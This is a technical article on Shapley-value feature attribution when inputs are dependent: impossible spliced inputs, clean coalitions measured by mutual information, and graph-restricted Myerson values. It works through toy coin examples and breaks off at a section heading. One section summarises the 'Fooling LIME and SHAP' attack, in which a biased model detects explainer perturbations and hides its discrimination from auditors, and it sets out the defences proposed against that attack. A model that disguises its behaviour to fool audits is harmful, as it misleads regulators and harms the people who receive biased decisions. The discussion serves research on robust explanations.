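# Restricting which feature coalitions count in Shapley explanations of models with dependent inputs

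## How Shapley explanations score features, and where impossible inputs come from

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how far each input, or feature, pushed the prediction up or down. Suppose a bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent, and the average applicant's at 12. An attribution divides the 18-point difference among income, age, past loans and the model's other inputs. The division is easy for a linear model, since each feature adds its coefficient times its value. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have no such coefficients, so many researchers have turned to the Shapley value, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

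### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by working together (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Any set of employees is a coalition S, and v(S) is the profit it makes. The problem is to decide how much of the full staff's profit each employee deserves.

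Shapley's answer is easiest to picture as a queue. The employees walk in one at a time, and each gets the change in profit at the moment of walking in. Someone who arrives after a colleague with the same skills may add very little, while the same person arriving first may add a lot, so one queue is not a fair basis for pay. The Shapley value averages over every possible queue. For d players, with P standing for the set of players ahead of player i in a given ordering, the score is

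φᵢ = (1/d!) × the sum, over all d! orderings, of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

Many orderings put the same players ahead of i, in a different sequence, so one can collect them and sum over coalitions instead:

φᵢ = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The two formulas are equal because the members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders and everyone else after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either one of the others, and 1/3 for joining both.

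These weights come from averaging over orderings, which makes every coalition size equally likely. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, that a plain average over coalitions would give almost no weight to very small and very large ones, because most coalitions of a large group are medium-sized.

In a Shapley explanation the players are features. A coalition is a subset S of the features, which the calculation treats as present while it treats the rest as absent. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present. With no features present that is the model's average output, and with all of them present it is the actual prediction. Four axioms then describe how the scores behave:

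- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Efficiency holds because, in any ordering, the steps lead from the empty coalition to the full one, and every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The stronger result is that no other scoring rule satisfies all four axioms, which accounts for much of the method's appeal. Acharya and de Raaij concede that additivity is harder to argue for than symmetry or the null player property. The theorem also assumes that every coalition has a value. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine a game's scores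 even if they are applied only to the games generated by its subgames, but those still include a subgame for each coalition. The uniqueness result therefore does not apply as it stands to a method that leaves some coalitions out.

### What an absent feature is

Unlike an employee, who can stay at home, a feature can't simply be left out of most models, because they need a number for every input. The absent features therefore have to be given values. The two common ways of doing this both average the model's output over many fill-in values.

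Write f for the model, x for the case under explanation, and X for a random case from the data. The marginal value function takes the absent features from the data without regard to the values of the present ones:

v(S) = the average of f(x on S, X elsewhere).

Some authors call it interventional or off-manifold. The conditional value function, also known as observational or on-manifold, takes the absent features from their distribution given the values of the present ones:

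v(S) = the average of f(X) among cases where X matches x on S.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional definitions of an absent feature agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise they define different games and yield different scores. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley explanations, defined absence conditionally but suggested using the marginal version in practice because conditional averages are hard to compute. Researchers still dispute which definition is right.

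The marginal version produces the impossible inputs. It combines the present features of the case being explained with values for the absent features taken from elsewhere in the data. If the features depend on one another, the combination may be one that could never occur. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes a model that takes the size and price of a house as inputs. To explain a prediction for a large house, SHAP holds the size fixed and fills in prices from the training data, some of which belong to small houses. The model then has to score a large house at a small house's price. Such an input is off-manifold, meaning that it has little or no probability under the data distribution.

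The training data contained no mansions at cottage prices, so nobody knows what the model will output for one. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, describe an image classifier that happens to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the explanation method represents absent pixels by blacking them out, its explanation of a real dog photograph may depend a good deal on that quirk.

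Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, separate the choice of how to remove features from the choice of how to summarise the results over subsets of features. (*Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 methods in a similar scheme and adds a further choice, which behaviour of the model to analyse; here it is always a single prediction.) The usual response to impossible inputs is to change the removal step by filling in absent features more realistically, but the summary step can be changed too. Ordinary Shapley values use all 2ᵈ coalitions, while leave-one-out, a much simpler method, uses only the full set and the sets with a single feature missing. One could keep the Shapley idea and use only some coalitions, ideally those that do not produce impossible inputs. The coalitions that a rule allows are its admissible coalitions.

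### Three coins and two models

A toy example shows the problem. Let X1 and X2 both record the same flip of a fair coin, and let X3 record an independent flip of a second fair coin. In real data, (X1, X2) is then always (0, 0) or (1, 1), never (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Model A outputs X3, plus 10 if X1 = 1 and X2 = 0. That combination never occurs in real data, so on real data Model A always outputs X3. The case to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.

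Model B outputs X1 XOR X3, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It does not use X2. The case to explain is (1, 1, 0), and the output is again 1.

Both models average 0.5 over real data, which leaves 0.5 to divide among the features in each case. The table gives the marginal value of every coalition. When X1 and X2 are both absent, the marginal method copies them together from one real case, so they still match. They can differ, making the input impossible, only when one is present and the other is absent.

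| Present features | v(S), Model A | v(S), Model B | Impossible inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| X1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| X3 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| X1, X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| X1, X3 | 6 | 1 | yes |
| X2, X3 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | no |

For the coalition that holds only X1 in Model A, the method fixes X1 at 1 and copies X2 from a random case. Half the time it copies a 0, which gives the model the impossible pair (1, 0) and adds the extra 10 to the output. The average therefore rises by 5, from 0.5 to 5.5. When X2 joins the coalition later, at its true value of 1, the pair is possible again and the extra 5 disappears.

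X1 comes before X2 in three of the six orderings. In those, adding X1 raises the output by 5 and adding X2 lowers it by 5. In the other three, neither changes the output. X3 adds 0.5 in every ordering. Averaging over all six orderings gives Model A marginal Shapley scores of 15/6 = 2.5 for X1, −2.5 for X2 and 0.5 for X3. Only X3 has any effect on the inputs the model will actually receive, but a reader of these scores would conclude that X1 and X2 are by far the strongest influences and push the output in opposite directions.

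These scores satisfy the Shapley axioms despite the mistake. They sum to 0.5, as efficiency requires, because the two false scores cancel. X1 is not a null player in this game, because it affects v. The error comes from the value function, and the Shapley formula carries it into the scores. Dropping coalitions carelessly does not help either. Leave-one-out, which compares the full coalition with each coalition of two, gives X2 a score of 1 − 6 = −5.

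The marginal method handles Model B better. Neither X1 nor X3 alone moves the average, because XORing a fair coin flip with a known value gives another fair coin flip. The average rises by the full 0.5 when the second of the two features joins the first. X1 is second in half the orderings and X3 in the other half, so the scores are (1/4, 0, 1/4). The method also feeds Model B many impossible inputs, in the same four coalitions, but they do no harm because the model ignores X2. The scores correctly credit X1 and X3 for a real interaction, a joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects.

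### An attack that used the impossible inputs

Model A is contrived. The best-known evidence on whether models like it occur in practice comes from researchers who built one on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with SHAP or LIME, another popular method that perturbs inputs and observes the output.

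The disguise combines three models. The first is the biased classifier, which in the experiments used only race or only gender. The second is a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant feature. The third is a detector, a random forest of 100 trees trained to tell real cases from the perturbed ones that explanation methods generate. If the detector labels an input as real, the combined model returns the biased classifier's prediction. Otherwise, it returns the harmless classifier's prediction. Real people therefore get the discriminatory decision, while the explanation is based mostly on the harmless classifier's behaviour.

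Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. Against SHAP, with one irrelevant feature as the decoy, the disguise moved the sensitive feature out of first place for 84% of held-out cases on COMPAS, 85% on German Credit and 100% on Communities and Crime. With two decoys, the rates fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. They attribute the drop to efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one is most informative. LIME did worse, with a single decoy ranking first in 91% to 100% of cases.

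The disguised model must keep discriminating against real people for the attack to succeed, but in the attack on SHAP, the detector sometimes misclassified real cases as perturbed. The disguised model matched the biased classifier on 91% of held-out cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime, compared with 100% for all three in the attack on LIME. This looks like an engineering problem, because when Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack for *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, their versions against SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on 97% to 99% of cases for Communities and Crime, 91% to 93% for COMPAS and 83% for German Credit.

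The experiment by Slack and colleagues does not show how much of the attack's success came from broken dependence between features. They followed a common shortcut and filled in absent features from ten cluster centres, each an average of many similar cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a cluster centre may not itself be a valid case. The detector could therefore have picked up on odd averages as well as odd combinations of features. Tests by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the averages mattered, because IME, an older Shapley method that fills in values from actual cases, was already quite hard to fool.

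Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also replaced the crude sampling in SHAP and LIME with generators that learn the training distribution. With the best generators, LIME became much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of one population that must add up to 1, and the generators probably failed to capture such a strict constraint. SHAP improved less than LIME. They suspect this is because SHAP still combines generated values with values from the case being explained, and the result can be unrealistic even if each part is plausible.

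Carmichael and Scheirer instead compared the model's output on each perturbed input with its outputs on the nearest real cases, and discarded the input if they differed too much. This exposed the features that the attack had hidden. On German Credit, for instance, the rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the features the model used was 0.24 with no attack, 0.12 under attack, and 0.27 under attack with the defence on. They could also detect every attack without a false alarm, although for LIME this worked only within a very narrow range of detection thresholds.

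Lin and colleagues bound how far apart two models' values v(S) can be. Under marginal filling-in, the bound is the largest gap between the models' outputs on any input, possible or impossible. Under exact conditional filling-in, it is the largest gap on inputs the data can produce. For example, Model A and a model that outputs only X3 never differ on real data, so their conditional scores must be identical. But they differ by 10 on an impossible input, so their marginal scores can differ, as they did above.

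The bound of Lin and colleagues covers only exact conditional averages and inputs with zero probability. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict income, with a deliberate bias by sex, and then fine-tuned it to reverse the effect of sex off the data manifold. Its predictions stayed the same on over 99% of test cases, but the marginal score for sex fell below zero, and the conditional scores, which they had to estimate, lost more than half their size. This does not contradict the bound, because they targeted regions of low probability rather than zero probability. It does show that, outside toy examples, being "off-manifold" is a matter of degree.

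More recent work has found the same weakness in the tools meant to check explanations. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack on the original three datasets and tested whether standard quality measures could tell a true explanation from a planted false one. Two measures based on perturbing features and observing the output were wrong in half of the 20 comparisons. A third, which estimates the model's output from similar real cases using only the top-ranked feature, was never wrong. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still ranks the vulnerability of such methods to deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in its field.

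The attacks show that someone can deliberately steer an explanation through a model's behaviour on impossible inputs. They do not establish how often ordinary, honestly trained models behave like Model A by accident.

### Two tests for a rule about coalitions

If impossible inputs come from particular coalitions, an obvious thing to try is leaving those coalitions out. One test of any such rule is whether it stops impossible inputs from reaching the model, and we can check this with Model A. A rule that succeeds should give X3 the whole 0.5 and nothing to the phantom effect of X1 and X2.

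The second test is whether the rule hides an influence, meaning that a feature or an interaction changes the model's output on real data but gets no score, or gets a score that conceals it. Model B is useful for this test because it has a real interaction between X1 and X3, which are statistically independent. The two tests conflict. For example, a rule that admitted only the empty and full coalitions would never create a spliced input, but it would leave only two values, 0.5 and 1, which can't distinguish X1 from X3, or either of them from X2, which Model B doesn't use.

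## Which coalitions can be evaluated without breaking the dependence

In the three-coin example, the marginal method fed the models impossible inputs for four of the eight coalitions. It produced no impossible inputs for the other four: the empty coalition, X3 alone, X1 with X2, and all three features. Each of these four contains both X1 and X2 or neither. This pattern holds in general and limits what any rule about coalitions can achieve.

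### When spliced inputs look like real data

When we explain many cases rather than one, each spliced input for a coalition S combines the present features of one case with the absent features of another. These two halves are independent of each other, even if they are dependent in real data. If X_S denotes the features in S and X_rest the others, real inputs follow the joint distribution P(X_S, X_rest), while spliced inputs follow the product P(X_S) × P(X_rest). Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) also observe, in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, that the marginal game depends on the data only through these products, one for each coalition.

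The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Between a joint distribution and the product of its two parts, this divergence is the mutual information:

I(X_S; X_rest) = the average, over real cases, of log [ P(X_S, X_rest) / ( P(X_S) P(X_rest) ) ].

Mutual information is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a fair coin flip carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two parts are independent. So the spliced inputs for S have the same distribution as real data exactly when the features in S are independent of all the features outside it. We call such a coalition clean.

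*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) traces the impossible combinations to the marginal method's assumption that features are independent. A clean coalition needs less than that. Features inside S may depend on one another as much as they like, and so may the features outside it, as long as no dependence crosses the boundary. (The use of mutual information as a test for coalitions is worked out here, and so are the proofs and calculations below that name no source.)

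### Clean coalitions are unions of independent blocks

If S is clean, its complement is clean too, because independence is symmetric. The overlap of two clean coalitions is also clean, though this is less obvious. If S and T are both clean, the features fall into four groups: A in both, B only in S, C only in T, and D in neither.

- Since S is clean, P(A, B, C, D) = P(A, B) × P(C, D).
- Since T is clean, and A lies inside it and B outside, P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B).
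- Together these give P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C, D).
- B is independent of C and D, again because S is clean, so the last two factors equal P(B, C, D).

A is therefore independent of everything else, which makes it clean. Unions are also clean, because we can build them from complements and overlaps.

For any feature, the intersection of all clean coalitions containing it is the smallest clean coalition that contains it. This is an independent block with no smaller one inside it. Two such blocks can't partly overlap, because splitting one into the parts inside and outside the other would give a smaller clean coalition containing the feature used to define that block. The blocks therefore partition the features, and the clean coalitions are exactly the unions of blocks. With k blocks, there are 2ᵏ clean coalitions.

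Statisticians had already proved this structure in work unrelated to Shapley values. *Identifying the irreducible disjoint factors of a multivariate probability distribution* (Gasse and Aussem, 2016) showed that the division of variables into irreducible independent blocks is unique. *Inferring the finest pattern of mutual independence from data* (Marrelec and Giron, 2023) proves that a split of the variables into two parts makes the parts independent exactly when it keeps every block whole. With k blocks, there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 such splits. Each split gives two clean coalitions, and the empty and full coalitions bring the total to 2ᵏ.

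The three coins form two blocks, {X1, X2} and {X3}, so four of the eight coalitions are clean.

### Why single features drop out

To score feature i, a Shapley calculation compares v(S ∪ {i}) with v(S). If both coalitions are clean, then {i} must be clean too, because it is the overlap of S ∪ {i} with the complement of S. This means that both coalitions can be clean only if feature i is independent of every other feature. In the coin example, this is true of X3 but not of X1 or X2.

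Loan applicants' ages are related to their incomes, and their incomes to their past loans, so all the features in such data may well form a single block. Then only the empty and full coalitions are clean, and, as with Model B, we can't distinguish the features from those two values. Suppose two fair coins agree 90% of the time. One model outputs the first coin and another outputs the second. For the case (1, 1), both models have a value of 0.5 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full one, so any rule limited to these values must give both models the same scores. The rule could split the difference of 0.5 equally between the coins, but that split would come from the rule and wouldn't show which coin the model uses.

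So no rule that only selects coalitions can score dependent features one at a time on inputs that preserve the dependence. One can instead score whole blocks of features, change how absent features get their values, or accept some inputs that break the dependence. For whole blocks, Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that the marginal and conditional versions of the scores agree.

Very little dependence can lead to this situation. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) give an example with three binary features in which seven of the eight combinations are equally common and the eighth, (1, 1, 0), never occurs. Because that combination is missing, every feature depends on the other two, and the number of clean coalitions falls from eight to two. Yet for each of the other six coalitions, only 3 in 49 spliced inputs (about 6%) have the missing combination.

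These figures are averages over explained cases, and a single case can be much safer. Mase and colleagues explain the case (0, 0, 0). If a coalition includes either of the first two features, that feature's value of 0 rules out the forbidden combination. Only the coalition containing just the third feature can produce it. A rule that chose coalitions separately for each case could use this if the forbidden combinations were known.

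### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Mase and colleagues point out that inputs spliced together from different observations range from unlikely to logically impossible. For example, the youngest defendant in a dataset is unlikely to have the longest arrest record but could, whereas no one can finish high school before being born. Mutual information does not distinguish between unlikely and impossible combinations, and a comparison with normally distributed features shows that it can be badly misleading about which kind is present.

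For two Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which follows from the statistic Marrelec and Giron use to test for independence. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.83 nats, more than the 0.69 nats between the duplicated coins X1 and X2. Half of the coins' spliced pairs are impossible, but every pair of values is possible for the Gaussians because their joint density is positive everywhere.

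The spliced pairs are still unusual. With both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real data and 1.41 after splicing. The features differ by more than three times the real-data figure of 0.45 in about 34% of spliced pairs, compared with about 0.3% of real pairs.

The share of spliced inputs that are impossible is at most 1 − e^(−I), where I is the mutual information, which equals the divergence between the real and spliced distributions. Sorting all inputs into two bins, possible and impossible, cannot increase that divergence. All real data falls into the possible bin, so if a share q of spliced inputs does too, the divergence after binning is ln(1/q), and I must be at least that large. For the duplicated coins the bound is one half, which equals the true share. For the Gaussians the bound is 56%, but the true share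 is zero.

If impossible inputs are the only worry, a weaker condition than independence is enough. A coalition S never produces an impossible input if every combination of values that can occur inside S is compatible with every combination that can occur outside it, however unlikely some of the pairings are. *Factored space models* (2024), a work on causality between levels of abstraction, contains a lemma showing that the sets of variables that meet this condition are closed under intersection and union. The same argument about blocks then applies, though the blocks may be smaller. The result for the coins does not change, but every coalition of the two Gaussians passes.

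Miroshnikov and colleagues give two examples that bear on whether the weaker condition is enough, one with impossible inputs and one without. In the first, one feature is a function of another plus limited noise, and the model outputs 1 in a rectangle where the noise is too small to put any data, and 0 everywhere else. The model is always 0 on real data, but its marginal scores are nonzero, equal and opposite, much like Model A's. In the second, X1 and X2 are noisy readings of the same quantity, and no combination of values is impossible. The models X1 + X2 + X3 and 2X1 + X3 give almost the same output on real data, and the difference vanishes as the noise shrinks. Their marginal scores for X2 still stay far apart, because the score is zero in the second model.

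In the second example, marginal scores correctly show that the second model ignores X2, which suits a person who wants to know what the formula does, but they give different explanations to two models that are practically interchangeable on real data. That is a problem for a person who wants scores to reflect behaviour on such data. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that if splicing lands in some regions vastly more often than real cases do, two models' marginal scores can differ by an arbitrarily large multiple of the difference between their outputs on real data. Two Gaussians with correlation 0.9 meet that condition, so ruling out impossible inputs doesn't make an explanation stable. Mase and colleagues note that in practice there is no reliable way to determine exactly which inputs are possible.

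### Honestly trained models on rare inputs

The disguised models built to fool SHAP were designed to misbehave off-manifold, but Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, looked at models that nobody had tampered with. They studied permutation importance, an older technique that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The shuffled inputs are the same as the spliced inputs for a coalition missing only that feature. They remark that in a model that uses both pregnancy and gender, shuffling pregnancy would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

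Their main simulation had ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9 on an underlying Gaussian scale. Stretching or squeezing each variable separately doesn't change mutual information, so with a correlation of 0.9 the pair again shares 0.83 nats. Every combination of their values is possible, but some are very rare.

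Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear models on 2,000 observations, and repeated this 50 times. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the right order. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the three others with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features in the right order.

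In a second simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the weights of the correlated pair to 0.8, so the pair's average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important. They tried seven correlations and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. As the sample grew, the inflated ranks disappeared when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong they shrank and stayed at 5 or above.

To see what was going wrong, they trained forests on 200 points with only two features, again with a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome depended on the first feature alone. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended little on the second feature, as they should. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from one end of the data or the other, depending on how its splits happened to fall. The second feature therefore changed the output there, and shuffling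 it made it look important. The neural networks' predictions away from the data instead varied widely from one training run to the next.

This small-scale evidence from 2019 concerns importance across a whole dataset, not Shapley scores for single predictions. Hooker and colleagues say only that some Shapley implementations share the flaw. Extrapolation also only partly explains the forest results. They add that two strongly correlated features together carry more signal, which leads the trees to split on them more often. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training can produce a mild form of Model A by accident, and that inputs don't have to be impossible to expose it.

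The linear models show that contaminated coalitions are not always harmful, since a model that extrapolates correctly also gives sensible predictions on unrealistic inputs. Model B was unaffected for a different reason, namely that it ignores X2. A clean coalition guarantees that the model is queried on realistic inputs, but a contaminated one may still give a useful value.

Hooker and colleagues also distinguish between learning about the process that generated the data, which was their aim, and auditing a fixed model, a difference that affects where their results apply. For their aim, a forest's predictions in regions without data are simply errors. An auditor might want to know about those predictions, particularly if the model could receive such inputs after deployment.

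### How much dependence is tolerable

Exact independence is rare in real data, so a usable rule needs some tolerance. One can get it by comparing the marginal v(S) with the conditional v(S). Assume that the model's output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does. For a given case, the two values are averages of the same function over two distributions of the absent features. They can differ by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over cases, the divergence is I(X_S; X_rest), and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. So

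average gap between marginal and conditional v(S) ≤ √( I(X_S; X_rest) / 2 ).

For outputs with a wider range, multiply the bound by the width of the range.

| Coalition | Mutual information (nats) | Impossible spliced inputs | Bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two Gaussians, correlation 0.1 | 0.005 | none | 0.05 |
| One of three bits with one forbidden combination | 0.09 | 6% | 0.21 |
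| One of two Gaussians, correlation 0.5 | 0.14 | none | 0.27 |
| X1 alone, among the three coins | 0.69 | 50% | 0.59 |
| One of two Gaussians, correlation 0.9 | 0.83 | none | 0.64 |

The bound is fairly tight for the coins. A model that outputs 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and 0 otherwise, has a conditional value of 0 and a marginal value of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 against a bound of 0.59. The bound is looser for the three bits, where a model that outputs 1 only on the forbidden combination has an average gap of 0.06 against a bound of 0.21. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

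Small dependences also add up. Suppose 20 features form ten pairs that are independent of each other, with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair. Splitting one pair removes 0.047 nats of dependence and allows a gap of up to 0.15. A coalition that takes one feature from every pair removes ten times as much, and the bound rises to 0.49. The bound can therefore be large for medium-sized coalitions even when every pairwise correlation is modest.

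The tolerance also has to be large enough to let single features back in. For any feature i and any coalition S without it,

I(X_S; the rest) + I(X_S and X_i; the rest) ≥ I(X_i; all other features),

where "the rest" means everything outside the coalition in question. The proof splits the right-hand side into what S tells us about i, and what the features outside both add once we know S. The first term on the left is at least as large as the first part, and the second term at least as large as the second. So at least one of the two coalitions in any comparison that isolates feature i must carry half of that feature's total dependence on the others. For X1 in the coin example, that is 0.35 nats in every comparison, whichever coalitions a rule admits. A tolerance strict enough to keep inputs realistic will exclude the strongly dependent features, and those are often the ones that people want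 to tell apart.

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), which studies connected coalitions, uses a stricter variant of mutual information for a different purpose, to bound the error from leaving coalitions out.

### Why pairwise graphs can miss a block

All of this assumes we know the blocks. An obvious way to find them is to test every pair of features for dependence, draw an edge between each pair that tests as dependent, and treat each connected piece of the graph as a block.

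A graph of pairwise dependence can miss dependence among three features. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent fair coin flips, and let Z3 = Z1 XOR Z2. Any two of the bits determine the third, so all three form one block, and only the empty and full coalitions are clean. But every pair is independent, so the graph has no edges and wrongly implies three separate blocks and eight clean coalitions. If Z1 alone is present, the method copies Z2 and Z3 from another case, and half the time the result violates Z3 = Z1 XOR Z2. The mutual information between Z1 and the pair (Z2, Z3) is 0.69 nats, the same as between two copies of one fair coin flip.

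The error can affect the Shapley scores. Suppose a model outputs 10 for the input (1, 0, 0) and 0 for everything else. That input is impossible because 1 XOR 0 is 1, so the output is always 0 on real data. For the case (1, 1, 0), the marginal values are 2.5 for Z1 alone, 2.5 for Z3 alone, 5 for the two together, and 0 for every other coalition. The resulting Shapley scores are 1.25 for Z1, −2.5 for Z2 and 1.25 for Z3. Someone who checked every pair of features for dependence would find none, and so would have no reason to distrust these scores.

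Tests on larger groups can find the block. Marrelec and Giron test every split of the features into two groups, but this takes 511 tests for ten features and more than half a million for twenty. Their test also assumes normally distributed data and uses only correlations, so it too would miss the dependence among the three bits, which are uncorrelated. The method treats groups as independent whenever it can't reject independence, so with little data it will tend to miss real dependence and pass coalitions that aren't clean.

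Gasse and Aussem test pairs of features while holding other features fixed, so the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of features. For instance, once we know Z3, Z1 and Z2 determine each other, which reveals the hidden dependence. But holding features fixed can also hide dependence. If three features are copies of one coin flip, fixing any copy makes the other two constant, and constants are independent. A graph that draws an edge only between features that remain dependent with all the others held fixed would therefore have no edges here, even though each copy determines the other two.

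Gasse and Aussem prove that the blocks match the connected pieces of a faithful Bayesian or Markov network. These are two standard kinds of dependence graph, and a network is faithful if it represents exactly the independences in the data. Gasse and Aussem offer three procedures. One assumes composition, which means that a feature independent of two others separately is also independent of them jointly. The XOR bits violate this. Another assumes a property called intersection, which the three copied coins violate. The third assumes nothing about the distribution.

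## Admitting only coalitions connected in a graph

Given a graph of the features, a natural rule is to admit only connected coalitions. A coalition is connected if we can get from any member to any other along edges without leaving the coalition. In "the film was not good", with an edge between each word and the next, "not good" is connected and "film good" is not. The rule is intuitive because a connected phrase looks more like real text than scattered words do. But it comes from game theory, where the reasons for it had nothing to do with realistic inputs.

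### Myerson's graph-restricted game

In 1977 Roger Myerson studied games in which players can cooperate only if they can communicate. The players are the nodes of a graph G, and the edges are their lines of communication. The members of a disconnected coalition can't all coordinate, so each connected piece, or component, acts alone. The review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) gives the resulting graph-restricted game as

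v^G(S) = the sum of v(C) over the connected components C of S.

The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value of v^G. It still averages over every ordering of the players, but it needs v only for connected coalitions. This can save a lot of computation. For example, when 20 features form a line, only 210 of the more than one million coalitions are connected.

In explanations, the average output, v(∅), is rarely zero, and the sum would count it once for every component. We therefore subtract it before summing, as Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Agents That Matter*, a study of how to divide credit among AI agents. Below, we write w(S) for v(S) − v(∅).

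Myerson proved that only one way of scoring players has both of these properties:

- Component efficiency: within each component of the whole graph, the scores add up to what that component earns by itself.
- Fairness: removing an edge changes the scores of the two players it joined by the same amount.

Component efficiency is weaker than the efficiency axiom. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) notes that the Myerson value is not efficient unless the graph is connected. An explanation that uses this value can therefore leave part of the gap between the prediction and the average output unassigned to any feature.

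Fairness, which requires that removing an edge change the scores of the two features it joins by the same amount, is also open to doubt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, a method for explaining models that take graphs as input, give the example of a review in which an edge joins "quite" to "good". Without that edge, "quite" is an isolated, neutral word and should lose most of its score, while "good" should lose little because it is positive by itself and has other neighbours.

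### Both tests on the three coins

In the dependence graph of the three coins, one edge joins X1 and X2, and X3 has no edges. The table compares the marginal values before and after the restriction. It also shows which coalitions are clean, meaning that the features inside are independent of those outside.

| Present features | Connected? | Clean? | w, Model A | w^G, Model A | w, Model B | w^G, Model B |
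|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | yes | no | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X2 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X3 | no | no | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X2, X3 | no | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X2, X3 | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The restriction leaves Model A's scores at (2.5, −2.5, 0.5), although only X3 should get any credit. The rule drops two of the four coalitions that produce impossible inputs, but it keeps {X1}, the source of the false 5, and then uses the value of {X1} to rebuild the value of {X1, X3}.

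This holds for dependence graphs in general. A connected coalition smaller than its component of the graph always has an edge leading out of it, so it is never clean. Connectedness depends on the edges inside a coalition, but the inputs are realistic only if no edge leaves it. The mismatch also affects the full coalition, which is the real case with nothing filled in, yet the rule classes it as disconnected and replaces its value with a sum.

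That replacement ruins the explanation of Model B. The model's only effect is the joint effect of X1 and X3, which no path connects, so every restricted value is zero. The scores are therefore (0, 0, 0), although the prediction is 0.5 above the average. Component efficiency still holds because both components have value zero by themselves.

Conditional values fix the problem in Model A, though not in Model B, because they never produce Model A's impossible pair. In Model B, knowing X2 reveals X1, so {X2, X3} is now worth 0.5 as well, but that coalition is also disconnected and the scores are still zero.

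*A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* describes the "efficient egalitarian Myerson value", which restores efficiency by sharing the missing amount equally among the players. Model B's scores become (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which add up to 0.5. But X2, which the model ignores, now gets as much credit as each of the two features it uses.

### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

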